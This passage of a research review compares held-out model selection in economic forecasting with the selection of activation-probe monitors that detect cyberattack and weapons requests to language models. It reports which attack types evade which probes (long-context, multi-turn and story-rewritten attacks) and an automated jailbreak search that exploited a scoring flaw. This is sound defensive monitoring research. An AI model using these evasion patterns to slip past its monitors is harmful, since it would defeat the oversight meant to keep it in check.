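Relying on in-sample tests is also difficult in practice, because an economist has to know how many models people tried in order to correct the tests for the winner's curse. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, points out that this number is often unclear in machine learning, since researchers adapt their search as they go.

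The two sides are largely answering different questions. An economist who wants to know whether a variable carries any information about future returns has good reason to use the full sample. An investor, like a developer about to deploy a monitor, needs to know whether a particular fitted model will predict well on new data. The objection about statistical power still matters to the developer, because with only 200 harmful examples, each one held out to compare monitors is one fewer to fit them.

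### Keeping the data in time order

Ordinary cross-validation assigns cases to folds at random, so with a time series, a model can train on 2009 and then "forecast" 2008. If the target is the change in unemployment over twelve months, the change from January 2008 to January 2009 shares eleven of its twelve months with the change from February 2008 to February 2009. When one is in the training folds and the other is in the held-out fold, the training data already contains most of the answer.

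Nikolopoulos gives a less obvious example of information leaking, in which an analyst rescales each variable by its average and spread over the full sample, including future data. In his volatility forecasts, random cross-validation improved the reported performance even in settings built to contain nothing predictable.

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo showed in 2018 that ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles the data, is valid for models that predict a series only from its own past values, as long as the errors are uncorrelated. Economists can seldom be sure that the errors are uncorrelated, so they usually fit models on earlier data and test them on later data.

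Forecasters then have to decide how much past data to use. An expanding window starts at a fixed date and grows by one period with each forecast. A rolling window keeps a fixed length and drops the oldest period as it adds the newest. The expanding window is better if the process is stationary, because more data reduces estimation error, but old observations can bias the forecasts if the process changes.

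A simple case shows the trade-off. Suppose the mean of a series rises by 0.01 a month, the monthly noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast is the average of the last m months. The expected squared error in estimating next month's mean is

1/m + (0.005 × (m + 1))²

The first term is variance and the second is the squared bias from using old data. The total is 0.09 for a 12-month window, falls to its minimum of 0.06 at 27 months, and rises to 0.37 at 120 months. If the forecast required estimating ten parameters instead of one, the variance would be about ten times as large and, with the same bias, the best window would be about 58 months. Larger models need longer windows, so they depend more on the past resembling the present.

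### Forecasting unemployment with 130 predictors

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, applied held-out selection to forecasts of next month's change in the US unemployment rate. The forecasts use 130 monthly series that begin in February 1960, including labour-market figures, prices, credit and asset prices.

Chi and colleagues forecast seven quantiles of the change. The change should fall below the 95% quantile 95% of the time, so that quantile describes how bad next month could plausibly be. For a quantile τ, each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast adds τ to the loss, and each unit by which it falls short adds 1 − τ. At the 95% quantile, the loss is therefore 0.19 for an outcome 0.2 points above the forecast and 0.01 for one 0.2 points below. They used this loss to fit the models and to choose among them, and it also limits the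 influence of extreme months. After the COVID-19 outbreak, forecasts from a model fitted with squared error became erratic, while the quantile forecasts remained plausible.

The first model used data up to January 1980 to forecast February 1980. The researchers then added a month of data, refitted the model, forecast the next month, and so on, in an expanding window. The forecasts up to the end of 1999 formed the validation set, and those from 2000 to 2024 formed the test set. After 1999 the architecture and the penalty stayed fixed, but the researchers still refitted the parameters every month.

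The candidates were small neural networks with zero, one or two hidden layers, 2, 4 or 8 units in each hidden layer, and 40 strengths of penalty on the squared weights. The activation function, which transforms each unit's output, left positive values unchanged and multiplied negative ones by 0, 0.5 or 1. A network with a multiplier of 1 is linear, and one with no hidden layers is a penalised linear regression. This gives 760 distinct combinations for each quantile, which were compared on 239 validation months. The first training window contains only 240 months, but even the linear regression has 131 parameters, and the largest network has about 1,100.

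A deep network with a strong penalty may be simpler in practice than a linear model with a weak one, so Chi and colleagues placed all the combinations on one scale. Their complexity index is

r = (variance of the model's fitted forecasts) / (variance of the fitted forecasts without a penalty)

where both variances come from the first training window. At r = 0 the forecast is always the same number, the historical quantile. At r = 1 the fitted forecasts follow the training data almost perfectly. For each of eleven levels of r, the researchers chose one combination of architecture and penalty to represent it.

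The table gives test-set results for the 5% and 95% quantiles. The top row is the average loss of the constant forecast. The other rows are differences from that loss, so negative numbers are improvements. Standard errors are in brackets. Chi and colleagues divided all losses by τ(1 − τ).

| Complexity index | 5%, network | 5%, linear | 95%, network | 95%, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant forecast) | 80.65 | 80.65 | 95.59 | 95.59 |
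| 0.1 | −0.10 (0.09) | −6.04 (4.41) | −16.59 (7.76) | −25.64 (10.36) |
| 0.2 | −4.50 (1.25) | −4.44 (6.58) | −27.46 (12.30) | −26.98 (12.20) |
| 0.5 | 14.43 (9.60) | 14.22 (9.60) | −19.63 (11.20) | −23.15 (11.38) |
| 1.0 | 66.45 (16.78) | 59.13 (16.65) | 28.56 (19.21) | 27.09 (13.55) |

At the 95% quantile, a network with an index of 0.2 had a loss 29% lower than the constant forecast's, while the unpenalised network's loss was 30% higher than the constant forecast's. The constant forecast was much harder to improve on at the 5% quantile, which describes unusually good months. The unpenalised network's loss was 82% higher at that quantile, a difference of about four standard errors. The predictors apparently give some warning of sharp rises in unemployment but little information about sharp falls.

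The best row of the table slightly overstates how well the procedure performs, because the researchers had to choose the complexity level on the validation set. The network did best on that set at 0.1 for both quantiles, where its test loss was 17% below the constant forecast's at the 95% quantile and practically the same at the 5% quantile. By the same rule, the linear model would have used 0.2 for the 95% quantile and 0.1 for the 5% quantile, and improved on the constant forecast by 28% and 7%. The standard errors are too large to show that the linear model is better, but the results give no reason to prefer the network.

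Chi and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the forecasts themselves, which were nearly identical with and without nonlinearity. They found the same for unemployment a year ahead and for industrial production. Their networks were small, so their results don't rule out gains from much larger ones. But they cite a 2024 study by Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar in which large language models adapted to time series also failed to beat linear methods on similar data.

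The penalty mattered far more than the architecture, and selection on held-out data chose the penalty well. The best complexity levels were between about 0.1 and 0.3 in both periods, even though the test period included the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Chi and colleagues expect validation and test accuracy to be close only if the set of hyperparameters isn't too large and "there are no major structural changes in the data".

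Several features of the exercise made that condition easier to meet. The researchers refitted the parameters every month, so the forecasts could follow gradual changes, whereas a developer may leave a monitor unchanged for much longer. They also ignored publication delays and later data revisions, which would probably have made real forecasts somewhat worse. Because they made the forecasts in retrospect, nobody could have changed their behaviour in response.

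### Shrinking every weight or dropping most of them

Chi and colleagues penalised squared weights, as in ridge regression, which keeps every predictor. The alternative is a sparse method such as the lasso, which keeps only a few.

In 2008, De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin compared the lasso with ridge regression for macroeconomic forecasting. According to Chi and colleagues, they found that the lasso forecast about as well as ridge regression, but that its choice of predictors was unstable. This instability is expected when predictors are nearly identical. If two measures of employment are almost the same, a lasso may keep either one, and a few extra months of data can reverse the choice while barely changing the forecast.

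Ridge regression instead shrinks the least-squares estimate most in the directions where the predictors vary least. In each direction it keeps a share d²/(d² + λ) of the estimate, where d² is the variance in that direction. With a penalty of λ = 1, it keeps 91% of the estimate where the variance is 10 and 9% where the variance is 0.1. In macroeconomic data, a few common movements such as the business cycle account for much of the variance, so ridge regression relies mainly on those. De Mol and co-authors showed that when predictors are strongly correlated, ridge regression becomes equivalent in large samples to a factor model, which summarises all the series by a few common components.

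Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri tested the idea of sparsity more directly in *Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity* (2021). Their method used the data to set the balance between dropping predictors and shrinking their coefficients. In applications from macroeconomics, microeconomics and finance, the results typically supported many different models, often with many predictors in each, rather than a single small set of predictors. The lasso guarantees of Escanciano and Parra require few relevant predictors and no near-copies, and macroeconomic data tend to violate both conditions.

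Shrinkage can itself do harm out of sample. Huber and Leeb (2012), in *Shrinkage estimators for prediction out-of-sample*, studied the James–Stein estimator, the first shrinkage method that statisticians proved to be better than maximum likelihood, which in this setting is ordinary least squares. It multiplies all p least-squares coefficients by the same factor. When the noise has variance 1, that factor is

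1 − (p − 2) / (sum of squared fitted values)

With three or more predictors, James–Stein always has a lower expected error than maximum likelihood at the training points, but its expected error can be higher at new points. In an example with 200 observations and 160 predictors, Huber and Leeb found true coefficients for which its expected error at new points was 4.27 times that of maximum likelihood.

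This happens when the signal lies in a direction where the training predictors barely varied. The fitted values are then small, so the formula treats the signal as noise and shrinks it heavily. New cases vary normally in that direction, so the predictions miss the signal that the estimator removed. In large samples, unfavourable coefficients of this kind almost always exist when there is more than one predictor for every nine observations, and the problem disappears below that ratio.

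Huber and Leeb also show that such cases are atypical. For any coefficients fixed in advance, the chance of drawing a training sample that makes them unfavourable goes to zero as the sample grows. With 160 predictors, 200 observations, and equal signal and noise variance, their large-sample formula gives a James–Stein error only about 36% as large as the maximum-likelihood error. The result is therefore a weak argument against shrinkage in ordinary forecasting, but it shows that an in-sample guarantee need not carry over to new data, even from the same population.

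Leeb and Senitschnig (2018), in *Prediction out-of-sample using block shrinkage estimators*, give a more favourable result for choosing among models fitted by shrinkage. They estimate each model's out-of-sample error from the training data, without a holdout set. If the data are i.i.d. Gaussian and the sample is large, the model with the lowest estimated error performs about as well as the best candidate, even when there are more candidates than observations. But their bound is very loose. For 1,000 models that each use half as many predictors as there are observations, it guarantees a result within about 10% of the best only with tens of billions of observations.

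### The dispute over very large models

The evidence so far favours strong shrinkage and simple models. But Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argue in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that, for the stock market, simple models severely understate how predictable returns are and models with more parameters than observations do better.

Their most striking example forecasts next month's market return from only the previous 12 months. It turns 15 variables, 14 of them from Welch and Goyal's data, into 12,000 features, each the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the variables. Many sets of coefficients on these features fit the 12 observations perfectly, and ridgeless regression gives the set with the smallest sum of squares.

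When a model has about as many features as observations, a perfect fit requires large, erratic weights, and the forecasts are poor. As more features are added, smaller weights are enough for a perfect fit, so the weights shrink without an explicit penalty. Test error therefore rises to a peak and then falls, a pattern known as double descent. In their working paper, Kelly and colleagues report that both the R² and the return per unit of risk generally increase with the number of parameters.

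Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, accepts that the strategy earned good out-of-sample returns but disputes the reason. When there are more features than observations, the forecast is always a weighted sum of the returns in the training window. The weights depend on how similar each past month's predictors are to the current month's. With thousands of these features, the similarity between two months is approximately

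exp(−2 × squared distance between their predictors)

The similarity between two months falls from 0.61 at a squared distance of 0.25 to 0.14 at a squared distance of 1. Variables such as the dividend-price ratio change slowly, so the most similar month within a 12-month window is usually the latest one, and its return gets the most weight. When the predictors are volatile, all past months look less similar, so every weight falls. The result is a momentum strategy that buys after recent gains and takes smaller positions in volatile times. According to Nagel, the regression would produce this strategy whether or not momentum was profitable.

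To check this, he built a strategy with no regression. It gives the last 12 returns linearly declining weights and divides their weighted sum by the recent variance of the predictors. Its information ratio, a measure of excess return per unit of risk, was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the model with 12,000 features. Controlling for this simple strategy reduced the large model's excess return by about two-thirds, and the remainder was not statistically significant.

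Nagel ran two further experiments on altered data. In the first, he added a component to past returns so that losses tended to follow gains. The large model still bought after gains, and its excess returns became negative. In the second, he removed most of the predictive content from the 15 variables while preserving their persistence and volatility, and the excess returns were nearly the same as on the real data. Almost all of the model's gains on the real data came before the 1970s.

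Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They measure complexity by effective degrees of freedom. To calculate these, they take the fraction of the unpenalised estimate that ridge regression keeps along each principal component of the features, add up the fractions, and add one for the intercept. A model with 1,000 features and an extremely strong penalty has about one effective degree of freedom, compared with 16 for an unpenalised regression on 15 features.

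Guo and colleagues reproduced double descent for windows of 12, 60 and 120 months. Test error fell as they added features but always stayed above that of a model penalised so heavily that it forecast the historical average. They proved that the best penalty is infinite if the features have no predictive power. They also proved that, under their assumptions, cross-validation finds a penalty that performs as well in large samples. Because the error curve also falls when there is no signal, a falling curve doesn't show that a large model has found one.

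Unlike Nagel, Guo and colleagues attribute the strategy's success to its correlation with the historical average. This correlation arises because the original model has no intercept and its features don't average zero. They think the same correlation explains the momentum strategies. Both accounts imply that the model extracted little from the economic predictors.

Other critics have questioned how performance was measured. Nagel cites Berk, who objected in 2023 that the reported performance is an average over 1,000 random draws of the features, which no investor could have earned. Buncic found in 2025 that the benefit of complexity disappears if one averages the forecasts across draws before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud replied that averaging many small models effectively creates a large one.

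Malamud and Kelly (2025) give a broader response in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, arguing that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish nominal from effective complexity and discuss how complex models learn from small samples.

Nagel's altered data are the most persuasive evidence on the 12-month model, because a model that had learned from the data to use momentum should have stopped using it once the pattern reversed. His longer windows of 60 and 120 months gave similar results. These results don't refute the general theory that large models can help when there is a signal and enough data to find it.

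The dispute also shows a limit of held-out scores. Nagel reproduced the performance figures by following the original procedure exactly, so the strategy's success on held-out data is not in dispute. But a fixed rule can do well for decades because it happens to suit the period. Likewise, a monitor might score well on held-out data by flagging long conversations, if the harmful ones in that collection happen to be longer. Comparing the monitor with a rule based only on length, or altering the lengths of the conversations, would reveal this.

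### Choosing the model and the window together

Kelly and colleagues paired a very large model with a very short training window. Other economists commonly choose a model first and a window afterwards, but Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* for choosing the two together. They divide prediction error into three parts, which come from using too simple a model, estimating it on limited data, and training it on outdated conditions. A larger model reduces the first part but increases the second. A longer window reduces the second but may increase the third.

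Held-out data can become outdated too. If an economist compares two models on the last ten years of data, the result may reflect conditions that no longer exist, but a comparison on the last three months will be mostly noise. Capponi and colleagues compare candidates in pairs, choose a separate look-back period for each comparison, and eliminate the losers. They prove that this procedure makes a final choice nearly as good as the best one in hindsight, even though it doesn't use information about when conditions changed. The proof assumes that observations are independent, but financial returns are not.

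They tested the procedure on 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. Its out-of-sample R² was 0.049, 14% higher than that of the best method with a fixed validation window and more than double that of a method that validated only on recent data. These figures use a forecast of zero as the benchmark instead of the historical average, so they aren't comparable with Welch and Goyal's.

The advantage varied across recessions. In 1990 the R² was 0.027, compared with 0.009 for the shortest fixed window and negative values for the medium and long windows. In 2001 it was 0.125, compared with 0.117 for the best long window and 0.071 for cross-validation. In the longer downturn of 2008, when the fixed windows had more time to adapt, it was 0.041 compared with 0.039.

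## Experiments that choose a monitor's architecture on held-out data

Held-out errors gave little reason to prefer one architecture over another in the unemployment forecasts. Architecture has mattered far more for some safety probes, but in the clearest case the validation set contained none of the prompts that would have shown the difference.

That case comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They compared probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed.

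### From many tokens to one score

A language model computes a separate vector of activations for every token, so a probe has to combine thousands of vectors into one score. Researchers call this step pooling. The simplest version, a mean-pooled linear probe, applies the same weights w to every token and averages the results over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) × Σ w·xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the activation vector of token j. An attention probe uses a weighted average instead, and learns from data which tokens should count most. It first passes each activation vector through a small neural network, which gives yⱼ, and then computes

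score = Σ aⱼ (v·yⱼ) / Σ aⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ)

The learned vector q determines how much each token counts, and v determines what that token contributes. The researchers used several pairs of q and v, called heads, and added up their scores.

The rolling-window probe takes the same weighted average over only ten consecutive tokens at a time, and keeps the highest result:

score = max over t of [ Σ aⱼ (v·yⱼ) / Σ aⱼ ], summing over tokens t − 9 to t

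A fourth design, MultiMax, skips the averaging and takes the highest single value of v·yⱼ for each head.

An invented example shows why pooling matters. Suppose a prompt contains 100 consecutive harmful tokens that each contribute +10, every other token contributes −1, and the attention probe gives a harmful token 150 times the weight of a harmless one. If the prompt has only 100 harmless tokens, the mean-pooled score is 4.5 and the attention score is 9.9. If it has 900,000 tokens in total, the scores fall to −1.0 and −0.8, so both methods would miss the attack at a threshold of zero. The rolling-window score is 10 for either prompt, because at least one window contains only harmful tokens. However, taking a maximum gives a very long harmless prompt many more chances to produce a high score by accident.

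### A validation set without long prompts

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but training probes on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training them on short ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested whether they worked on long ones. The table shows where each type of data appeared.

| Type of data | Training | Validation | Test |
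|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts, short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless cybersecurity requests, attacks spread over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long harmless prompts, long attacks, known jailbreaks, attacks rewritten by Gemini | No | No | Yes |

Even the ordinary prompts differed, since all of them were about coding in the test set and none were in the validation set.

The researchers set each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error on the validation data:

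weighted error = Σ wᵢ × errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

False positives on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on harmless cybersecurity requests 2. Only ordinary prompts and short attacks were available for validation, so the weighted error is (50 × false-positive rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55. One extra percentage point of false positives raises the weighted error as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. An appendix also lists validation counts for other types of data, including 429 long attacks, with no explanation of how they were used.

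The next table gives test results for six of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a prompted classifier.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean-pooled | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
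| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Designed by automated search | 9.74% | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

On short attacks, the only kind in the main validation data, the attention probe and the rolling-window probe differed by less than two points. On long attacks, the attention probe missed 87.88% of them and the rolling-window probe missed 3.03%. Those percentages match 203 and 7 misses out of 231 attacks, so the difference isn't due to chance. A developer who compared the two probes only on short prompts would have had little warning of this difference.

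The attention probe failed because of its training data. When the researchers trained the same architecture on long prompts, it missed only 1.34% of long attacks. MultiMax, by contrast, caught nearly every long attack but flagged 7.76% of long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%.

No probe was best on everything. The selected probe still missed 26% of the attacks spread over several turns and 42% of the attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. Using MultiMax-style pooling at test time, with the same trained probe, lowered the miss rate on the rewritten attacks to 23%.

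Pooling also matters for short texts, though the best method can differ. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports results averaged over 20 domains, with no text longer than 512 tokens. A probe that used only the last token had an AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for taking the maximum and 0.853 for averaging over all tokens. Taking the activations from a different part of the layer changed the AUROC by less than 0.005.

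### Choosing a seed or choosing an architecture

Training starts from random parameter values set by a number called the seed. Kramár and colleagues trained each architecture from 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. Compared with using the seed with the median validation error, this reduced test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points across architectures, but by only 0.3 points for the median architecture.

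Architecture made a larger difference than seeds. With median seeds, the best design had a test error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the mean-pooled linear probe. This 3.9-point gap is 13 times the 0.3-point gain from seeds, and the researchers advise developers to prioritize architecture search over extensive seed tuning.

The ratio of 13 partly reflects a weak baseline. On a set of academic classification tasks, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while a logistic regression from earlier work, which is also linear but uses only the last token, reached 0.944. They attribute the gap to learning rates, batch sizes and penalties that they had tuned for much larger probes. The same settings may have hurt the linear probe's performance on cyberattack prompts. The ordinary attention probe is a fairer baseline, and its median seed had a test error of 3.8%. The best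 design improves on that by a little over one percentage point, about four times the typical gain from seeds.

The seed with the lowest validation error did not always have the lowest test error. For the attention probe, that seed had a test error of 3.5%, while another of the 100 seeds had 1.8%. For a linear probe with a moving average, the chosen seed did slightly worse on the test set than the median seed. Developers can avoid choosing a seed by averaging the scores of probes trained from different seeds. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with three attention probes.

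To check whether the ranking of architectures was due to lucky seeds, Kramár and colleagues used a bootstrap. They repeatedly drew 100 seeds from those they had trained, picked the one with the lowest validation error for each architecture, and compared the test errors of the selected probes. The rolling-window probe beat the mean-pooled linear probe every time and the attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. It beat the probe from the automated search 51% of the time and its own variant with MultiMax pooling 48% of the time, so there is no basis for ranking the top three. Because every draw uses the same test prompts, even the 99.6% only measures how well the result holds up with new seeds, and the result could still change with new prompts.

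### An automated search over architectures

One of those three designs came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite programs. It scores each new version automatically and gives the best ones back to the language model as examples for the next round. The researchers started it with an attention probe and let it try about 2,500 architectures.

Early in the search, AlphaEvolve rediscovered MultiMax and added learned weights for the heads. The final design multiplies each token's features by learned gates and keeps both the highest and the lowest value of each feature across the prompt. It is trained with a lasso penalty and a second penalty that discourages features from duplicating each other.

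On the search's own error measure, the final design closed about half the gap between the original attention probe and a perfect one. The improvement was smaller in the main comparison, from 3.53% to 2.53%. Kramár and colleagues think some of the search's early progress was luck, because a candidate trained from a good seed could look like a better design. This is the same best-of-many bias, here across 2,500 candidates, and they reduced it by training each candidate from several seeds.

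A search can also exploit mistakes in the scoring. When the researchers used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreak prompts, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring counted a missing response as a successful attack. The researchers changed the scoring and recommend also tracking measures that the search isn't optimising.

### Test results and the final choice

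Several decisions in the Gemini study depended on data that also appeared in its test results. The first was the choice of probe. Kramár and colleagues chose it after comparing test errors, and justified it with a bootstrap that also used test errors. The bias from this choice is probably small, since the leading designs were nearly tied and the team passed over two short-prompt designs with slightly lower test errors, one of them because its results were more uncertain.

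A bigger problem is that long prompts had already influenced the design of the probes. The researchers developed MultiMax because they had seen attention probes fail on long prompts, and they drew on MultiMax when they designed the rolling-window probe. The automated search also included error rates on some long prompts in its score. The 3.03% miss rate is a reasonable estimate for more long attacks of the same construction, in which a harmful request sits before, after or among the contents of several code repositories. It is much less useful for predicting the miss rate after a change in the data that nobody had anticipated. The attention probe's 87.88% is a better indication of how high the miss rate can be after such a change.

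Kramár and colleagues argue that the search didn't contaminate their results much, because its designs also did well on the academic tasks with a different language model. But those tasks use short prompts, and an ordinary attention probe did equally well on them, so the results can't show how much the search gained from having seen long prompts.

The researchers also changed the weights in the error measure once, raising the weight of a missed attack from 1 to 5 after seeing very high miss rates. Under the old weights, the selected probe missed 10% of long attacks and 70% of the rewritten ones. Its overall error by that measure was 0.88%, almost the same as the 0.94% for an attention probe that missed 92% of long attacks.

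The overall errors are also hard to reproduce. Applying the stated weights to the selected probe's nine published error rates gives 4.2%, not the reported 2.64%. The separate error rates for each type of data are therefore a better guide than the overall errors.

### The Iris Cyber Probe

Alfano and colleagues separated selection from testing more strictly, setting their thresholds on validation data and leaving them unchanged for every later test. Their monitor, the Iris Cyber Probe, is recurrent, meaning it keeps a running summary of the conversation (128 numbers) and updates it with each token. A token's score can therefore depend on everything before it.

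Their main data are agentic traces, records of an AI agent's work that include user messages, the agent's reasoning and its tool use. A language-model judge divided each trace into chunks, such as a single request or action, and labelled each one harmful or harmless.

Alfano and colleagues used validation data to choose the layer and other settings for each rival architecture. They chose the settings with the highest average of two recalls, one for harmful chunks and one for traces containing any harm, each at a 5% false-positive rate. The Iris probe kept one configuration throughout, so the comparison gave every rival a good chance to match it.

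The table shows results on the test traces. Partial AUROC covers only false-positive rates up to 10% and is rescaled so that random guessing still scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

| Monitor | Partial AUROC, chunks | Partial AUROC, whole traces |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (recurrent) | 0.884 | 0.950 |
| Mamba-2 (recurrent) | 0.878 | 0.947 |
| Local attention with recurrent memory | 0.875 | 0.949 |
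| Global attention | 0.871 | 0.951 |
| Small neural network on each token | 0.835 | 0.939 |
| Fixed-query attention | 0.786 | 0.930 |
| Kimi K3, prompted | 0.781 | 0.910 |

Standard errors are between 0.005 and 0.010. The top four probes are close together on both measures. Fixed-query attention, which pools tokens the same way as the Gemini attention probe, scored about 0.1 lower than Iris at locating harmful chunks but only 0.02 lower at recognising harmful traces. Comparing architectures is therefore more useful to a developer who wants to stop an agent in the middle of a harmful action than to one who only reviews flagged conversations afterwards.

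The labels mattered even more for locating harm. In one matched pair of recurrent probes, training on a single label per trace raised the partial AUROC for whole traces from 0.943 to 0.960, but lowered it for harmful requests from 0.896 to 0.654.

At the threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless traces, Iris caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. Iris also flagged more harmless chunks, 10.8% compared with 7.2%. Most of the harmless chunks Iris flagged must have come from traces that contained harm elsewhere, because it flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in those traces and only 0.8% in entirely harmless ones. The researchers read some of these flagged chunks and many appeared to be harmful, so the judge had probably mislabelled them.

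The results varied considerably across outside datasets with the thresholds frozen. Iris flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, below the 5% target. The harmless validation traces were deliberately difficult, so ordinary coding was easier to recognise as harmless. Fixed-query attention flagged 1.62% of the sessions, and the prompted language models flagged at most 0.09%.

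The probes ranked differently on isolated requests than on agentic traces. Iris caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones. Fixed-query attention, the weakest probe on agentic traces, caught 81.1% and flagged 6.3%. Kimi K3 caught slightly fewer, 75.5%, but flagged only 2.9% of harmless requests. A developer who picked a probe for its performance on agentic traces would have gained little or nothing on requests like these.

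Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks from Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Shade had made 15,507 attempts to get harmful help from Beam, and 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. Iris flagged 1,195 of the successes by the end of the response and missed 87, or 0.56% of all attempts. Before monitoring, Shade had succeeded at least once on 77 of 88 harmful behaviours. Iris missed at least one success on 16 of those.

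Shade never received feedback from Iris, so the result measures recall, about 93%, on a fixed set of attacks designed to beat Beam's defences. An attacker who saw the alarms could adapt, so the 0.56% does not estimate how often such an attacker would succeed. The training data also included other traces from Gray Swan, so the attacks may not have been entirely new.

In a separate experiment, Alfano and colleagues compared the effect of architecture with the effect of training data. They trained probes either on synthetic traces alone or on a similar number of chunks from a mix of synthetic traces, real deployments and outside vendors. On test traces from deployments and vendors, Iris, the strongest architecture, had a partial AUROC of 0.698 with synthetic data and 0.836 with mixed data. Fixed-query attention, the weakest, reached 0.713 with mixed data, slightly better than Iris with synthetic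 data alone. In the Gemini study, by contrast, a better pooling method made up for most of the missing training data. The results may differ because the long attacks in the Gemini study contained the same kinds of harmful request as the short ones, surrounded by more text, while the deployment traces probably differed from the synthetic ones in content as well.

### Designs at Anthropic and OpenAI

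In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic chose a simpler, linear probe but gave it activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed to the training data.

With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. Versions that used fewer layers let through more. Two changes to training also helped, and worked best together. One averages scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd token can't trigger an alarm. The other gives most weight to the tokens that the probe already scores as most harmful. Without this weighting, training would push the probe to treat the harmless opening of a conversation as suspect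 if the conversation later turned harmful.

The researchers then combined the probe with a fine-tuned classifier, and chose how much weight to give each by minimising successful attacks on the test set. This makes the reported result somewhat optimistic, though probably not by much, since they tuned only one number and equal weights did almost as well. They also used the same exchanges to compare layers and training methods, so the 1.4% may be slightly too low.

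According to Alfano and colleagues, the probe that Makelov and colleagues at OpenAI described in November 2026 applies a small neural network to each token, then pools the outputs using fixed-query attention and a decay. The labels apply to whole turns of a conversation. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Reflection AI have chosen four different designs, each using its own data and language model. Alfano and colleagues tested probes similar to the other companies', trained on their own labels, but did not reproduce the original systems. None of these results shows which company's design would do best on the same task.

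### Shrinkage and sparsity in probes

The strength of the penalty mattered most in the unemployment forecasts, but researchers who build probes have paid much less attention to it. Kramár and colleagues and Alfano and colleagues both used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. The strength was 0.003 in the first study and 0.01 in the second, and neither team varied it in its search.

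The strength of the signal is a likelier explanation for the difference than the ratio of data to parameters. The economic series contain little information about next month's unemployment, so an unpenalised model mostly fits noise. A language model's activations apparently contain a lot of information about whether a request is harmful. Kramár and colleagues trained on only 3,175 prompts, passed through them 1,000 times, and saw little or no overfitting on their validation data. The ratio of data to parameters doesn't explain the difference, since the Iris probe has about three labelled chunks per parameter and the penalised linear regression for unemployment started with just under two months of data per parameter.

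Alfano and colleagues found that when there were few labeled training examples, probes could overfit and get worse on held-out data with more training, so the team used validation data to decide when to stop. Stopping early keeps the weights closer to their starting values, which has much the same effect as a regularization penalty.

More flexible probes also need more data, as larger forecasting models do. With 10,000 labelled chunks, the Iris architecture was no better at locating harm than a small neural network without memory. With larger training sets it did better than that network, and it was still improving at a million chunks. Anthropic's linear probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the available training data. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem with attention probes, which have to learn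 which tokens matter as well as what they mean. When one class was rare in the training data, they did consistently worse than linear probes with mean pooling, and balancing the classes helped substantially.

Some researchers do tune the penalty. In *attention probes*, EleutherAI used five-fold cross-validation to compare four strengths of weight decay, including zero. In the largest comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested five kinds of ordinary probe on 113 datasets. For logistic regression, they tried ten strengths of penalty on the squared weights, spanning a ten-billion-fold range. At the layer they used, penalised logistic regression was the best of the five more often than nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees, principal components or small neural networks. The comparison doesn't isolate how much the penalty contributed.

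Kantamneni and colleagues mainly set out to test a form of sparsity. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any token. Many of these features seem to correspond to recognisable concepts, so a probe that uses only a few of them might need less data and overfit less. The researchers kept the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty.

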